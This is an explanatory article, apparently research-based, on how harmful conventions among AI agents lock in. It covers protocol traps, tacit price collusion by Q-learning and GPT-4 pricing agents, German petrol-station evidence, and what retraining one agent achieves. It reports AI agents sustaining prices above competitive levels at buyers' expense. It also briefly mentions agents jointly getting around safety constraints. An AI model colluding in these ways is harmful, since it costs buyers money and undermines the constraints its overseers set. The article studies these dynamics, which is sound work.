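# Harmful conventions among deployed AI agents: how they lock in and who can dislodge them

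## Conventions among AI agents and when they lock in

An AI agent is an AI system that acts repeatedly on someone's behalf, for instance by setting a shop's prices or bargaining with another agent over a delivery date. Its operator is the firm or person who deploys it and decides whether to change it. Much of the literature calls the party an agent acts for its "principal", who is usually also the operator. When agents of different operators meet often enough in marketplaces or over networks, their behaviour can settle into a pattern, such as a common message format, a customary order of making offers, or a price level that none of them undercuts.

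Many such patterns are useful, but some do harm. A message format can leave everyone's traffic open to theft, and a price level can cost buyers a good deal of money. An operator who wants to end a harmful pattern may achieve little by changing its own agent, since that agent still has to deal with all the others. How much the change achieves depends on what holds the pattern in place. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has fairly precise tools for analyzing this.

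### Equilibrium, convention and norm

*On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997) defines a Nash equilibrium as a combination of strategies in which no agent benefits from switching while all the others keep theirs. Suppose warehouse robots from several suppliers share aisles and all keep to the right. A robot that moved to the left would run into oncoming robots, so keeping right is an equilibrium. Keeping left would also be an equilibrium, which makes keeping right a convention.

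The standard analysis of conventions comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose book on the subject appeared in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis counted a regularity R as a convention in a population when, each time a certain situation recurs:

1. all members follow R;
2. each expects the rest to follow it;
3. their preferences over the possible combinations of actions roughly agree;
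4. if all but one follow R, everybody wants the last one to follow it as well;
5. the same would hold for some rival regularity that nobody can follow together with R.

Lewis added that these facts must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Clause 4 requires more than an equilibrium, in which no participant wants to depart, because it also requires that the others not want that participant to depart. The robots satisfy clause 4 because a robot on the wrong side is a nuisance to all of them.

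Lewis was writing about people, and his account fits software imperfectly. A pricing program may have no beliefs about what its rivals know. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have attacked the common-knowledge condition even for people. Tyler Burge argued that participants need not know of any alternative, since an isolated society may believe that its language is the only possible one and still speak it by convention. Shoham and Tennenholtz studied programs that only tracked how much each of their strategies had earned and picked the one with the highest total. They proved that in a certain class of games, this rule eventually brings the whole population to a shared convention. For AI agents, a convention can therefore be defined more loosely as one of several possible stable patterns, which the agents follow because the others follow it.

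AI agents that follow different conventions can fail to coordinate even when each convention is a good one. In a small experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now an old model, on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles (pull to the right) and another on Indian rules (pull to the left). The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

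According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), self-interest is enough to keep people following a convention once they expect others to follow it, whereas a norm typically requires something they would rather not do if nobody were watching. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people comply with a norm when they believe that enough others comply and that enough others expect them to, perhaps with punishment for those who don't. For example, suppliers' agents might refuse to quote to any purchasing agent that passes their quotes to a competitor. Each purchasing agent could save money by passing quotes around, and refrains only because of the boycott. If the boycott ended, purchasing agents would start sharing quotes, whereas the robots would go on keeping right with nobody to punish them. Punishment can also protect bad norms. In experiments by Abbink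 and colleagues (2017), which the same entry cites, punishment by peers kept inefficient norms in place.

### A protocol that nobody can afford to leave alone

A protocol is a set of shared technical rules that agents use to exchange messages with each other or with tools. In a simple invented example, 100 agents with different operators each use one of two protocols, an old and insecure one called A or a better one called B. An agent can deal only with agents on the same protocol, so its earnings depend on how many others use that protocol. If x is the share of agents on B, each agent on A earns 4(1 − x) and each agent on B earns 6x.

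Each agent earns 4 if everyone uses A and 6 if everyone uses B. Both situations are equilibria, and everyone prefers universal B. But if one operator switches its agent from A to B while the other 99 agents stay with A, the share x is only 0.01, and the operator's income falls from 4 to 0.06.

B gives a higher payoff than A when 6x exceeds 4(1 − x), which happens once x exceeds 0.4. The threshold is the same when agents switch one at a time. If 39 agents have switched, the next operator's payoff would fall from 2.44 to 2.40 by switching, so that operator stays with A. If 40 have switched, the next operator's payoff would rise from 2.40 to 2.46, and every operator after that also gains by switching. Researchers run experiments on tipping points to look for such thresholds in real groups.

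By the same formulas, the agents on B earn more than they did under the old convention only when 6x exceeds 4, which requires more than two-thirds of the population to be on B. With 41 agents on B, the switchers earn 2.46 and the rest earn 2.36, whereas all of them earned 4 before anyone switched. A gradual switch therefore leaves everyone worse off for a time, even though everyone is better off once it is complete.

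This is lock-in: a convention persists despite a better alternative because no participant can leave on its own or finds it worthwhile to do so. If the participants would be better off leaving together, the lock-in is a participant trap. Economists have long studied lock-in in technical standards. In the position paper *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI. They argue that there is a risk that deploying powerful systems among others that adapt can tip the whole into a bad equilibrium, and that network effects, dependence on infrastructure and habit may then make escape difficult or impossible.

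The example depends heavily on the assumption that an agent must choose one protocol. If an agent could run both for a small fee, the first operator to adopt B would lose only the fee, and the trap would be much weaker. Lewis's fifth clause contains the same condition, since it requires a rival regularity that nobody can combine with the existing one.

### A price that nobody undercuts

Two sellers each let an agent set a high or a low price in every round. The table gives one seller's profit.

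| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Price high | 10 | 2 |
| Price low | 15 | 6 |

If the sellers meet only once, each earns more by pricing low, whether the other prices high (15 rather than 10) or low (6 rather than 2). Both therefore price low and earn 6 each. This one-off equilibrium price is the competitive price, the benchmark economists use to measure collusion.

Repetition changes the calculation because a seller can respond tomorrow to today's undercutting. Suppose each agent prices high until either undercuts the other, after which both price low forever. Whether this threat works depends on how much the sellers care about later rounds. The discount factor, δ, measures this as a number between 0 and 1, the present value of one unit of profit in the next round. At δ = 0.9, a profit of 10 in the next round is worth 9 today, and a profit of 10 in the round after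 that is worth 8.1. The factor is below 1 because money later is worth less than money now, and because the market may close before the next round.

A seller who undercuts gains 5 at once (15 instead of 10) and loses 4 in every later round (6 instead of 10). In today's terms the loss is 4(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which sums to 4δ/(1 − δ). Undercutting does not pay if

4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, so 4δ ≥ 5 − 5δ, so δ ≥ 5/9.

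For example, at δ = 0.5, keeping prices high forever is worth 20 and undercutting is worth 21, so the arrangement collapses. At δ = 0.6, keeping prices high is worth 25 and undercutting is worth 24, so it holds.

The threat is also believable because, once both agents price low for ever, neither can do better by raising its price. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, outline the general proof that if some outcome gives every player more than an equilibrium of the one-off game does, sufficiently patient players can sustain it by threatening to revert to that equilibrium for good. Fudenberg and Maskin credit an early version of the result to the economist James Friedman.

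The theorem shows only that high prices can last. It doesn't explain how two sellers would reach the high price without talking. Low prices in every round are also an equilibrium, at any discount factor. The threat also works only if each agent can see what the other charges.

Collusion is coordination that benefits the participants at the expense of outsiders. It is tacit when the participants have made no agreement. Hammond and colleagues give the example of the German petrol market, where adaptive pricing software began to spread widely in 2017. According to the research they cite, adoption raised margins by 28 per cent where two stations competed and by 9 per cent across all markets with more than one station. They read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their strategies to collude. It isn't possible to tell from margins alone whether the algorithms used anything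 like the threat above.

High prices of this kind are not strictly a convention in Lewis's sense. The economist Robert Sugden used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game with the same structure, to argue that Lewis's definition was too narrow. Each player in that game wants the other to cooperate, whatever it does itself, so the two are not solving a coordination problem. But people who meet repeatedly can settle into cooperation backed by retaliation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sugden and Peter Vanderschraaf therefore drop clause 4. Under their wider definition, the high price is a convention. It also resembles an enforced norm because punishment sustains it, though neither program needs to have a view about what the other ought to do.

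### Who would welcome a joint change

An observer would have trouble telling the two games apart, because in both, every agent keeps to the pattern and an operator who departs alone loses by it (in the price game, if δ is above 5/9). The games differ in what the participants would earn if they all changed together. Operators who move jointly from A to B raise their payoff from 4 to 6, so those stuck on A would welcome help in leaving it. Sellers who move jointly from high prices to low see their payoff fall from 10 to 6, so they have good reason to keep prices high. The benefit of lower prices would go to buyers, who do not appear in the table.

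This strongly affects which remedy is appropriate. Operators may only need to meet and agree on a day to move to B, but cartels form when sellers meet to discuss their prices.

Economists would describe the contrast using Pareto optimality. An outcome is Pareto optimal for a group if nobody in it can gain without somebody else in it losing. Universal use of A is not Pareto optimal for the operators, while the high price is Pareto optimal for the sellers. The low price is not Pareto optimal for the sellers, so from their point of view competition is a trap, though the public has good reason to keep them in it. Asking whether the participants would like to leave together therefore shows who will help with a change, but not whether the change is good.

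Some norms are neither participant traps nor collusion against outsiders. A hypothetical example is a norm that a buyer's agent must state its budget before the seller's agent names a price. A deal in that order is worth 2 to the seller and 1 to the buyer, and a deal in the reverse order is worth 1 to the seller and 2 to the buyer. If the two agents insist on different orders, there is no deal and both get nothing, so neither side gains by abandoning the norm on its own. Game theorists call this structure the Battle of the Sexes. The norm isn't a participant trap, because buyers would vote for a joint change but sellers would vote against it. It isn't collusion against outsiders either, because the losers take part in the norm themselves.

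With those numbers, the buyers cannot compensate the sellers for switching and still benefit, because they would gain exactly what the sellers lose. If the reverse order were worth 4 to buyers, they could pay the sellers 2 to agree to it and both would be better off, so the norm would be a trap if side payments were possible. With the original numbers, using a shared coin toss to decide the order for each deal would give each side 1.5 on average, which is fairer but still leaves the sellers worse off than under the current norm. In a mixed case, one therefore has to work out separately how a joint change would affect each class of operator.

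Another kind of case looks like a trap, but getting every agent to switch together would not be enough to fix it. Trivedi and colleagues imagine competing reservation agents that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, until restaurants overbook in response and tables stand empty in fully booked dining rooms. All the users might prefer no phantom bookings, but if every agent stopped, the first to start again would get the best tables. Restraint would therefore need some continuing penalty for agents that break it, unlike Protocol B, which sustains itself once everybody uses it.

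### The Cooperative AI Foundation's classification

In a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues classify failures among AI agents by the agents' objectives and by whether cooperation between them is desirable. Other researchers have since adopted this classification. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same objective. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different objectives. The term covers any outcome in such a setting that is not Pareto optimal, such as an overfished lake or a war. Collusion is cooperation where competition would be better, as in markets.

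Being stuck on protocol A is roughly miscoordination. On a strict reading, it might be conflict, because operators on different protocols have slightly different interests during a changeover. The high price is collusion. The budget norm fits none of the three categories, since both orders of dealing are Pareto optimal, so neither counts as conflict, and no outsider is harmed. The categories also don't show how persistent a failure is. A failure of any of these kinds may end as soon as one operator changes its agent, or may outlast every attempt to end it.

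The paper also lists seven risk factors for such failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. It uses "network effects" to mean how the structure of a network's connections shapes its overall behaviour. Economists use the phrase more narrowly, for a product that becomes more valuable as more people use it, and this narrower effect drives the protocol game.

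Usage still varies. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion between language models in simulated markets, draws on the three categories and also cites a list of open problems from Idowu and colleagues (2026), including how to tell harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses "collusion" for agents jointly getting around safety constraints that bind each of them individually, a sense unrelated to prices. The Cooperative AI Foundation's February 2025 announcement, *New Report*, acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

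### What deployed agents add

People have long been stuck with bad standards and high prices. Deployed AI agents differ from human traders and engineers in ways that affect lock-in.

Deployed AI agents have many owners and no central designer. Hammond and colleagues warn that remedies that rely on every agent using the same learning algorithm, or on rewriting the agents' objectives, are unlikely to help when self-interested firms build their agents independently.

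AI agents deal with each other frequently and automatically, which pushes the discount factor towards 1. This hardly matters in the two-seller example, where the threshold is only 5/9, but it matters with more sellers. In a textbook model, n firms split a market equally, and one that undercuts takes all of it for a single round, after which the price falls to cost. The threshold there is 1 − 1/n, or 0.95 for twenty firms. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, the discount factor is about 0.91 for firms that reprice annually and about 0.99 for firms that reprice monthly, so twenty firms could sustain a high price if they repriced monthly but not if they repriced annually. Agents that watch rivals' prices continuously also notice undercutting sooner, which may well matter more in practice than patience.

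Many agents will probably be copies of a few models. Hammond and colleagues expect this if current trends continue, because only well-funded companies can build the leading models. Copies may converge on a pattern without exchanging messages. Some decision theorists hold that an agent should cooperate with a close copy of itself in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, because the copy will probably make the same choice. The price game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so two sellers' agents that reasoned this way would both set high prices, even without threats or later rounds. We don't know how often deployed models reason this way. Shared models also let the model supplier, the company whose model runs in many operators' agents, influence more agents than any single operator can.

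Agents carry past behavior forward through memory and training. Trivedi and colleagues describe AI systems that retrain, fine-tune and adapt to one another after deployment. A newly installed agent therefore meets partners whose stored records or learned strategies already contain the old convention, and it may learn the convention from them. Experiments on retraining a single pricing agent test whether this happens.

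### Persistence without lock-in

A bad pattern can also last because operators are slow to switch. If half the agents in the protocol game have moved to B, a user of B earns 3 and a user of A earns 2, so an operator still on A would gain by switching immediately. Trivedi and colleagues observe that AI systems can adopt in days a policy change that might take an organisation months, so the delay is more likely to lie with the people who approve the change than with the software. To tell slowness from lock-in, one has to look at what an operator would earn by changing alone, since the age of the pattern is a poor guide.

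Lock-in also doesn't occur when one operator runs all the agents. If a firm's fifty delivery robots have picked up the same bad habit, fixing it may be a hard engineering problem, but the firm can change all fifty at once without needing anyone else to change their behaviour.

Even when agents have different owners, a harmful pattern may not lock in. Hammond and colleagues recount that in 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon, each reacting to the other, pushed the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. Neither seller could expect to find a buyer at that price, so either would have gained by correcting its own bot.

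## What happens when one pricing agent is retrained

In the price game, two sellers' agents both charge the high price, and each operator would lose by departing from it. Suppose one operator retrains its agent to price low anyway. This is a unilateral change: one operator retrains, replaces or reprograms its agent while the others leave theirs as they are. The argument that such a change must fail runs as follows:

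1. The rival's agent responds by cutting its own price.
2. The response costs the operator more than the lower price brought in.
3. The operator therefore reinstates the old agent, or the new agent, which learns from its profits, drifts back to the high price.

At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the high price has a present value of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Undercutting earns 15 at once and 6 in every later round, for a present value of 15 + 54 = 69. An operator that undercuts therefore loses 31, nearly a third of the value of keeping the high price.

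The old price returns only if the rival, unlike the one in that example, eventually raises its price again. If the rival prices low forever, the operator does best to price low too. Suppose instead that after an undercut in the first round, both agents price low for two rounds and return to the high price in the fourth. A single undercut is then worth 15 + 5.4 + 4.86 + 72.9 = 98.16, which is less than 100, so even this mild retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable here.

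Buyers gain in both versions, and they gain most when the rival responds to a price cut by pricing low permanently. The change fails for the operator if it earns less than before, but it fails for buyers only if the old price comes back. Until then, buyers gain while the operator bears the loss. If a court ordered one seller to price low permanently, the other would do best by pricing low as well (6 rather than 2), and buyers would keep the benefit. By contrast, an operator who moves to a better protocol alone loses money without helping anyone.

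Most of the evidence on whether real learning programs behave as the argument requires comes from simulations of one fairly simple method, Q-learning.

### How Q-learning works

Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that have earned high rewards. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation, called a state, and a column for each price it could charge next. In these pricing studies, the state is usually the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the last round. Each cell holds a Q-value, which estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state and choosing well afterwards.

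In each round, the agent:

1. finds the row for last round's prices;
2. charges the price with the highest Q-value in that row or, with some probability, a random price, so as to explore;
3. observes its profit and the new situation;
4. updates the cell it has just used.

The update is a weighted average of the old estimate and the new evidence:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next row)

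The learning rate, α, is the weight given to the new evidence. Suppose a cell holds 90, the agent earns 10, and the best cell in the next row holds 100. With δ = 0.9, the new evidence is worth 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100. With α = 0.15, the cell moves from 90 to 91.5.

Only one cell changes per round, so learning is slow. The share of random prices shrinks over time, so the agent visits fewer and fewer situations, and the cells for the rest keep their values from the early, noisy rounds.

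A pricing agent's policy is the full rule for which price to charge in each situation. When a single agent learns in an environment that doesn't change, Q-learning converges on the best possible policy under certain conditions, the most important being that the agent keeps trying every action. This convergence isn't guaranteed when two agents learn at the same time, because each keeps changing the other's environment.

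### The forced price cut

The best-known experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). It simulates two sellers whose products are similar but not identical and cost 1 each to make. The competitive price is about 1.47, and joint profit is highest at about 1.93. Each agent chooses among 15 prices, so its table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The discount factor is 0.95.

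They ran 1,000 sessions, stopping each one when neither agent's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds. They measured the profit gain, which is 0 per cent at the competitive profit and 100 per cent at the monopoly profit. It averaged 85 per cent in their main experiment. Nobody had instructed the agents to collude, and the agents could not exchange messages.

To find out what kept the price high, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to undercut its rival for a single round, then let it return to its learned policy. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and in most cases both were back at the old price after five to seven rounds. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 however large the forced cut had been. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases and typically reduced the agent's discounted profits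 by 3 to 4 per cent.

They concluded that the agents had learned to punish undercutting. Two other findings supported this conclusion. After a small forced cut, both agents went below the forced price before raising their prices again, which would be odd if prices were just returning to their usual level. The profit gain also fell when punishment could not work, to only 16 per cent with a discount factor of 0.35, and roughly 12 points of that could have come from the coarse list of prices. Agents with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish undercutting, gained little more than that.

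When an agent departs from its policy for one round, its rival responds, and the response usually makes the departure unprofitable. But a retrained agent has a new policy that its rival has never played against, and it does not return to the old one after a round.

### Giving an agent a new rival

Calvano and colleagues came closer to retraining when they paired trained agents from different sessions. Each agent had learned to charge high prices with its original partner. The agents kept learning but no longer tried random prices. The profit gain fell immediately from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then rose again. The new pairs settled at a somewhat lower profit than the original pairs, in less than a tenth of the time that the original learning had taken. When the researchers switched random exploration back on, the new pairs could regain the original level.

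If agents keep learning during this test, it can't separate what an agent brings with it from what it learns afterwards. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, therefore switched learning off. They used much the same market, with 20 prices and a range of production costs. In training, their profit-based index of collusion ranged from 0.70 to 0.87, depending on costs. In new pairings, profits fell on average to the competitive level and stayed there however long the frozen agents played. When the new rival also had different costs from the old one, the index fell by 72 per cent on average. When learning was switched back on, much of the collusion returned, but only after so many rounds that they thought it unlikely to be feasible in a real market.

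Pairs that had settled on the same high price often had very different policies for every other situation. An agent from one pair and an agent from another might therefore have settled on the same price but still fail to reach it when matched with each other.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on a larger scale. They trained 1,024 pairs in the original 15-price market, froze them, and played 2,000 random matchings between agents from different pairs. Their collusion index uses prices instead of profits, with 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. It fell from 0.669 within the original pairs to 0.134 across them, which corresponds to a drop in the average price from about 1.78 to about 1.53. In 7.4 per cent of matchings, prices ended up below the competitive level. The index was about as low (0.138) when the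 matched agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

| | Original pairs | New pairs at first | After further learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues (profit, learning on) | 85% | about 20% | somewhat below the original level |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues (profit, learning off, then on) | 70–87% | about the competitive level | fairly high |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (price, learning off) | 67% | 13% | not tested |

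In all three experiments, a change of partner broke the high price, even when the newcomer was itself used to high prices. Where learning continued, the high price largely came back. How long buyers benefit before it returns depends on how often sellers reprice. Calvano and colleagues followed their new pairs for about 40,000 rounds, which would take roughly four and a half months at one round every five minutes, or more than four and a half years at one round an hour. By then, costs, products and probably the software would have changed.

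### Do the agents really punish?

Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by a scheme of rewards and punishments, and regard other high prices as a failure to optimise. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso looked for such a scheme in their frozen pairs and didn't find one.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first confirmed the original result. In 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price after a forced undercut, and in 92 per cent of pairs the undercut was unprofitable. Then they forced one agent to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival responded with the same price cut and the same return afterwards. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin had reported this response in an earlier study of the same market. It would be very strange for a cartel member to retaliate when its partner charges more, although, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concede,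 a punishment rule in game theory may react to any departure, including an increase.

The structure of the agents' tables explains why they return to the old price. Once learning stops, each round's prices fully determine the next round's, so play follows a fixed route through the 225 possible situations. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every situation eventually leads to the same price pair or the same repeating cycle of prices. These agents would therefore return to the old price after any disturbance, whatever its cause. Pairs with random numbers in their tables also returned after a disturbance, but less often than the trained pairs (70 per cent of trials, against 99 per cent) and more slowly (14 rounds, against 5).

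Calvano and colleagues had already noticed that, in 92 per cent of their sessions, the agents returned to the long-run prices from every possible starting point. They took this as a sign that the agents had learned to restart cooperation after a breakdown. The two teams agree that the agents return to these prices but disagree about what to infer from it.

Two more tests cast doubt on whether the agents had learned punishment as a general skill. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso set each agent against a hand-written program that charges a high price until somebody undercuts it, and then charges the competitive price for ever. An agent that understood punishment should have kept its price high, but 77 per cent of the agents undercut within four rounds and lost the high price for good. The researchers also wrote punishment rules by hand into tables the same size as the agents' own. These rules worked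 as intended, so the agents could have learned such a rule but did not.

The study's most important result for retraining is that almost all the agents could have earned more by changing their own policy while their partner's stayed frozen. Allowing for everything the partner would do in return, the best possible response earned 17.5 per cent more than the agent's own policy on average, and up to 94 per cent more. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already doing as well as they could.

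This seems to contradict the finding that undercutting doesn't pay, as well as Calvano and colleagues' report that in about half of their sessions both agents were playing a best response, and that even a clever opponent could hardly exploit them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reconcile these results by reading the older check as a test of a single changed price, after which the agent returns to its usual policy. Their own calculation also lets the agent change everything it does afterwards.

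In the price game, a rival might price low after an undercut and return to the high price only after a round in which both agents priced low. If an agent trained alongside it has a clumsy habit of raising its price immediately after undercutting, one undercut earns it 15, 2 and 6 in the first three rounds, then 10 a round. At a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 94.56, less than the 100 from keeping the high price. But if the agent stays low in the second round, it earns 15 and then 6, the rival returns to the high price, and the agent can undercut again. Repeating this forever is worth 107.37. The rival's response therefore deters an agent that keeps its old habit, but an operator can make undercutting profitable by retraining the agent properly.

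Before this audit, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues defended their interpretation in *Algorithmic Collusion*, arguing that agents that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. They were replying to a different challenge, from John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, whose simulated agents explored mechanically.

For frozen agents of this kind, the evidence now favours a convention specific to each pair over a learned rule of punishment. The collapse in new pairings is hard to reconcile with a rule that agents carry from one partner to another, and a threat of punishment is weak if it leaves a sixth of the profit available to a better-planned departure. The punishment theory still has some support, because the profit gain depends on memory and patience, as the theory predicts, and a simple return to a resting point doesn't explain why the agents so often pass through low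 prices on the way. The newer study is also limited because its main population trained for a fixed two million rounds, with restarts, whereas the original experiment waited for the agents to settle. Under the original procedure, which was repeated for only five pairs, the average gain from the best response shrank to 10.4 per cent.

### What the two readings predict for retraining

Suppose an operator retrains its pricing agent by trial and error against a rival's frozen agent. If the rival has learned an effective punishment, the high price is the best reply, and a competent learner will end up charging it again. If the pair merely had a shared habit, the learner should find a more profitable policy. A frozen rival doesn't change, so the guarantee for a single Q-learning agent applies, provided that the agent explores enough. By Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's figures, the new policy would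 on average be worth 17.5 per cent more than the old one, so the operator would have no reason to reverse the change. The profit figure doesn't show how buyers would fare, since some profitable departures may involve only small or occasional price cuts.

Suppose the operator instead installs an agent trained elsewhere. If the original agents had learned a general rule of punishment and forgiveness, prices should rise again within a few rounds. If they had learned a habit specific to their pairing, it would not help the new pair raise prices. In this case, the experiments clearly support the second prediction.

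An agent that always charges the competitive price would lower prices under either interpretation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tried this with all 2,048 agents, and the collusion index averaged 0.12. The operator of such an agent gives up its share of the collusive profit while the agent is in place, but the frozen rival cannot restore the old price.

Buyers' prospects are worse when the rival's agent keeps learning, as firms would probably prefer. The re-matching tests with learning on suggest that the two agents would learn to charge high prices again, provided the retrained agent can also learn. So for these simple agents, retraining only one fails to help buyers mainly because both agents learn afterward, and much less because the rival retaliates immediately.

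Lopes de Moraes and De Losso draw a similar conclusion about remedies. Adding a competitor, rotating the agents or retraining one of them destroys coordination among frozen policies, and nothing in those policies helps rebuild it. The claim covers only frozen policies, because agents that keep learning can re-establish high prices over tens of thousands of further rounds, though they must charge real prices while they relearn and lose some profit. In their view, authorities that want lower prices should worry less about detecting threats and more about disrupting pairings of agents. If the agents keep learning, one disruption would presumably not be enough, and the next would have to come before they had finished relearning.

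An experiment by Calvano and colleagues suggests that sellers could adapt to this. An extra seller entered and left the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average. This hindered collusion more than any other change they tried, but the profit gain, at below 60 per cent, was still far above the competitive level. These agents had experienced the disruption throughout their training, whereas the re-matched agents had not encountered it before.

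Eschenbaum and colleagues also tested agents that could see only their own last price, so each agent's table had 20 rows instead of 400. With so little information, the agents could not adapt closely to one particular partner. At the higher production costs, they still learned to charge high prices, and those prices barely changed when the agents met new rivals. Eschenbaum and colleagues infer that the real danger may be that firms coordinate on the design of their agents, even if each firm trains its own.

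Once frozen, such an agent cannot punish a rival for undercutting, because it never observes the rival's price. In the price game, an operator facing it could undercut in every round and earn 15 × 10 = 150 in today's terms instead of 100. The design protects the high price against a new rival that behaves the same way, but not against an operator who deliberately retrains an agent to undercut.

### Deep reinforcement learning

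All of these experiments used tables. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which estimates the value of every price in every situation. Learning about one price also shifts the network's estimates for similar prices. Calvano and colleagues expected that such methods could learn faster. If so, prices would recover sooner after one agent was retrained, and buyers would benefit for a shorter time. A network might also respond more sensibly to situations it had rarely encountered, so it might coordinate better with an agent it hadn't trained with.

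Research not specifically about pricing also gives reasons to expect the same dependence on one partner. Eschenbaum and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Marc Lanctot and others, which found that agents trained together commonly adapt too closely to one another's policies. They also cite evidence that deep-learning agents adapt too closely to their training environment, and that adding randomness to the environment doesn't reliably prevent this.

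The argument that the agents must return to some repeating pattern relies on a short, fixed list of situations, so it doesn't apply to neural networks. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso leave open whether deep-learning agents learn real punishment strategies. They note that anyone with access to such agents could test this by freezing them, giving them new partners and forcing their prices up as well as down. The results for table-based agents are therefore weak evidence about more advanced pricing software, and weaker still about agents built on language models.

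### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations that adopted automated pricing software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that adopting the software raised a station's margins only if the station had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

Stations don't announce what software they use, so the researchers had to infer it. Two of them describe the method in Clark and Ershov (2023), a summary of the study in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks, and about a fifth of stations qualified.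 Stations that adopt may differ from the rest in other ways, so the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to estimate the effect of the software itself.

According to Clark and Ershov, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 per cent where every station had adopted, compared with markets where none had. Hammond and colleagues quote lower figures, 9 and 28 per cent, from an early draft of the study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020).

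The result fits the view that high prices come from a group of agents rather than any one of them, since there was no measurable gain when only one of two stations adopted the software. The study covers only stations that started using the software, so it doesn't show whether margins would drop again if one of two adopters removed it. If the remaining agent had learned to keep prices high, it might continue to do so for some time after its rival removed the software. A station that expected margins to fall would have good reason to keep the software.

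Clark and Ershov report that where all stations in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing, a station became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut immediately with its own, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. This looks more like punishment, or a policy of matching any lower price, than the indiscriminate reaction of the simulated agents. A station owner who switched to a policy that set lower prices might therefore meet quick retaliation of the kind the original argument describes.

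It is also not known whether competing stations bought their software from the same company. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census to find out. If neighbouring stations share a supplier whose program pools their data, that program may itself be coordinating their prices. Retraining or replacing one station's agent would then leave the arrangement in place for all the others.

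## What happens when one language-model agent is replaced

A Q-learning agent stores its habits in a table of numbers built up against one particular rival, and those habits mostly broke down when researchers gave it a new rival. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. To build an agent on one, the operator writes a prompt in plain language instead of training the agent for its market. The model also brings general knowledge, including whatever its training text contained about competition and price wars. In each round, the agent reads its instructions and a record of its past dealings, then replies with a price or a message. The model normally stays the same from round to round, so anything the agent has learned about its partners has to be in that record.

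"Replacing" such an agent can therefore mean switching to another company's model, rewriting the prompt or deleting the record. Installing a fresh copy of the same model under the same prompt amounts to deleting the record. An agent that keeps its record could carry a habit to a new partner without retraining. But a fresh copy with no record might also go straight back to the old pattern, because the model itself tends to behave that way.

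### How the prompt moves prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. In every round, each agent saw its production cost, both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous round. Neither agent knew the demand formula or that its rival was a program, and they could communicate only through prices.

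Both versions of the prompt made the user's long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. The first also told the agent not to undermine profitability. The second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and said that a seller who undercuts its competitor will typically sell more. Neither mentioned collusion or retaliation.

Over 21 runs of 300 rounds with each prompt, both versions led to prices above the competitive level. The second prompt produced an average price of about 1.69. The first produced clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits close to the monopoly level. Agents with the first prompt consistently said, when asked, that lower prices sell more, so the second prompt had not told the agents anything new about demand.

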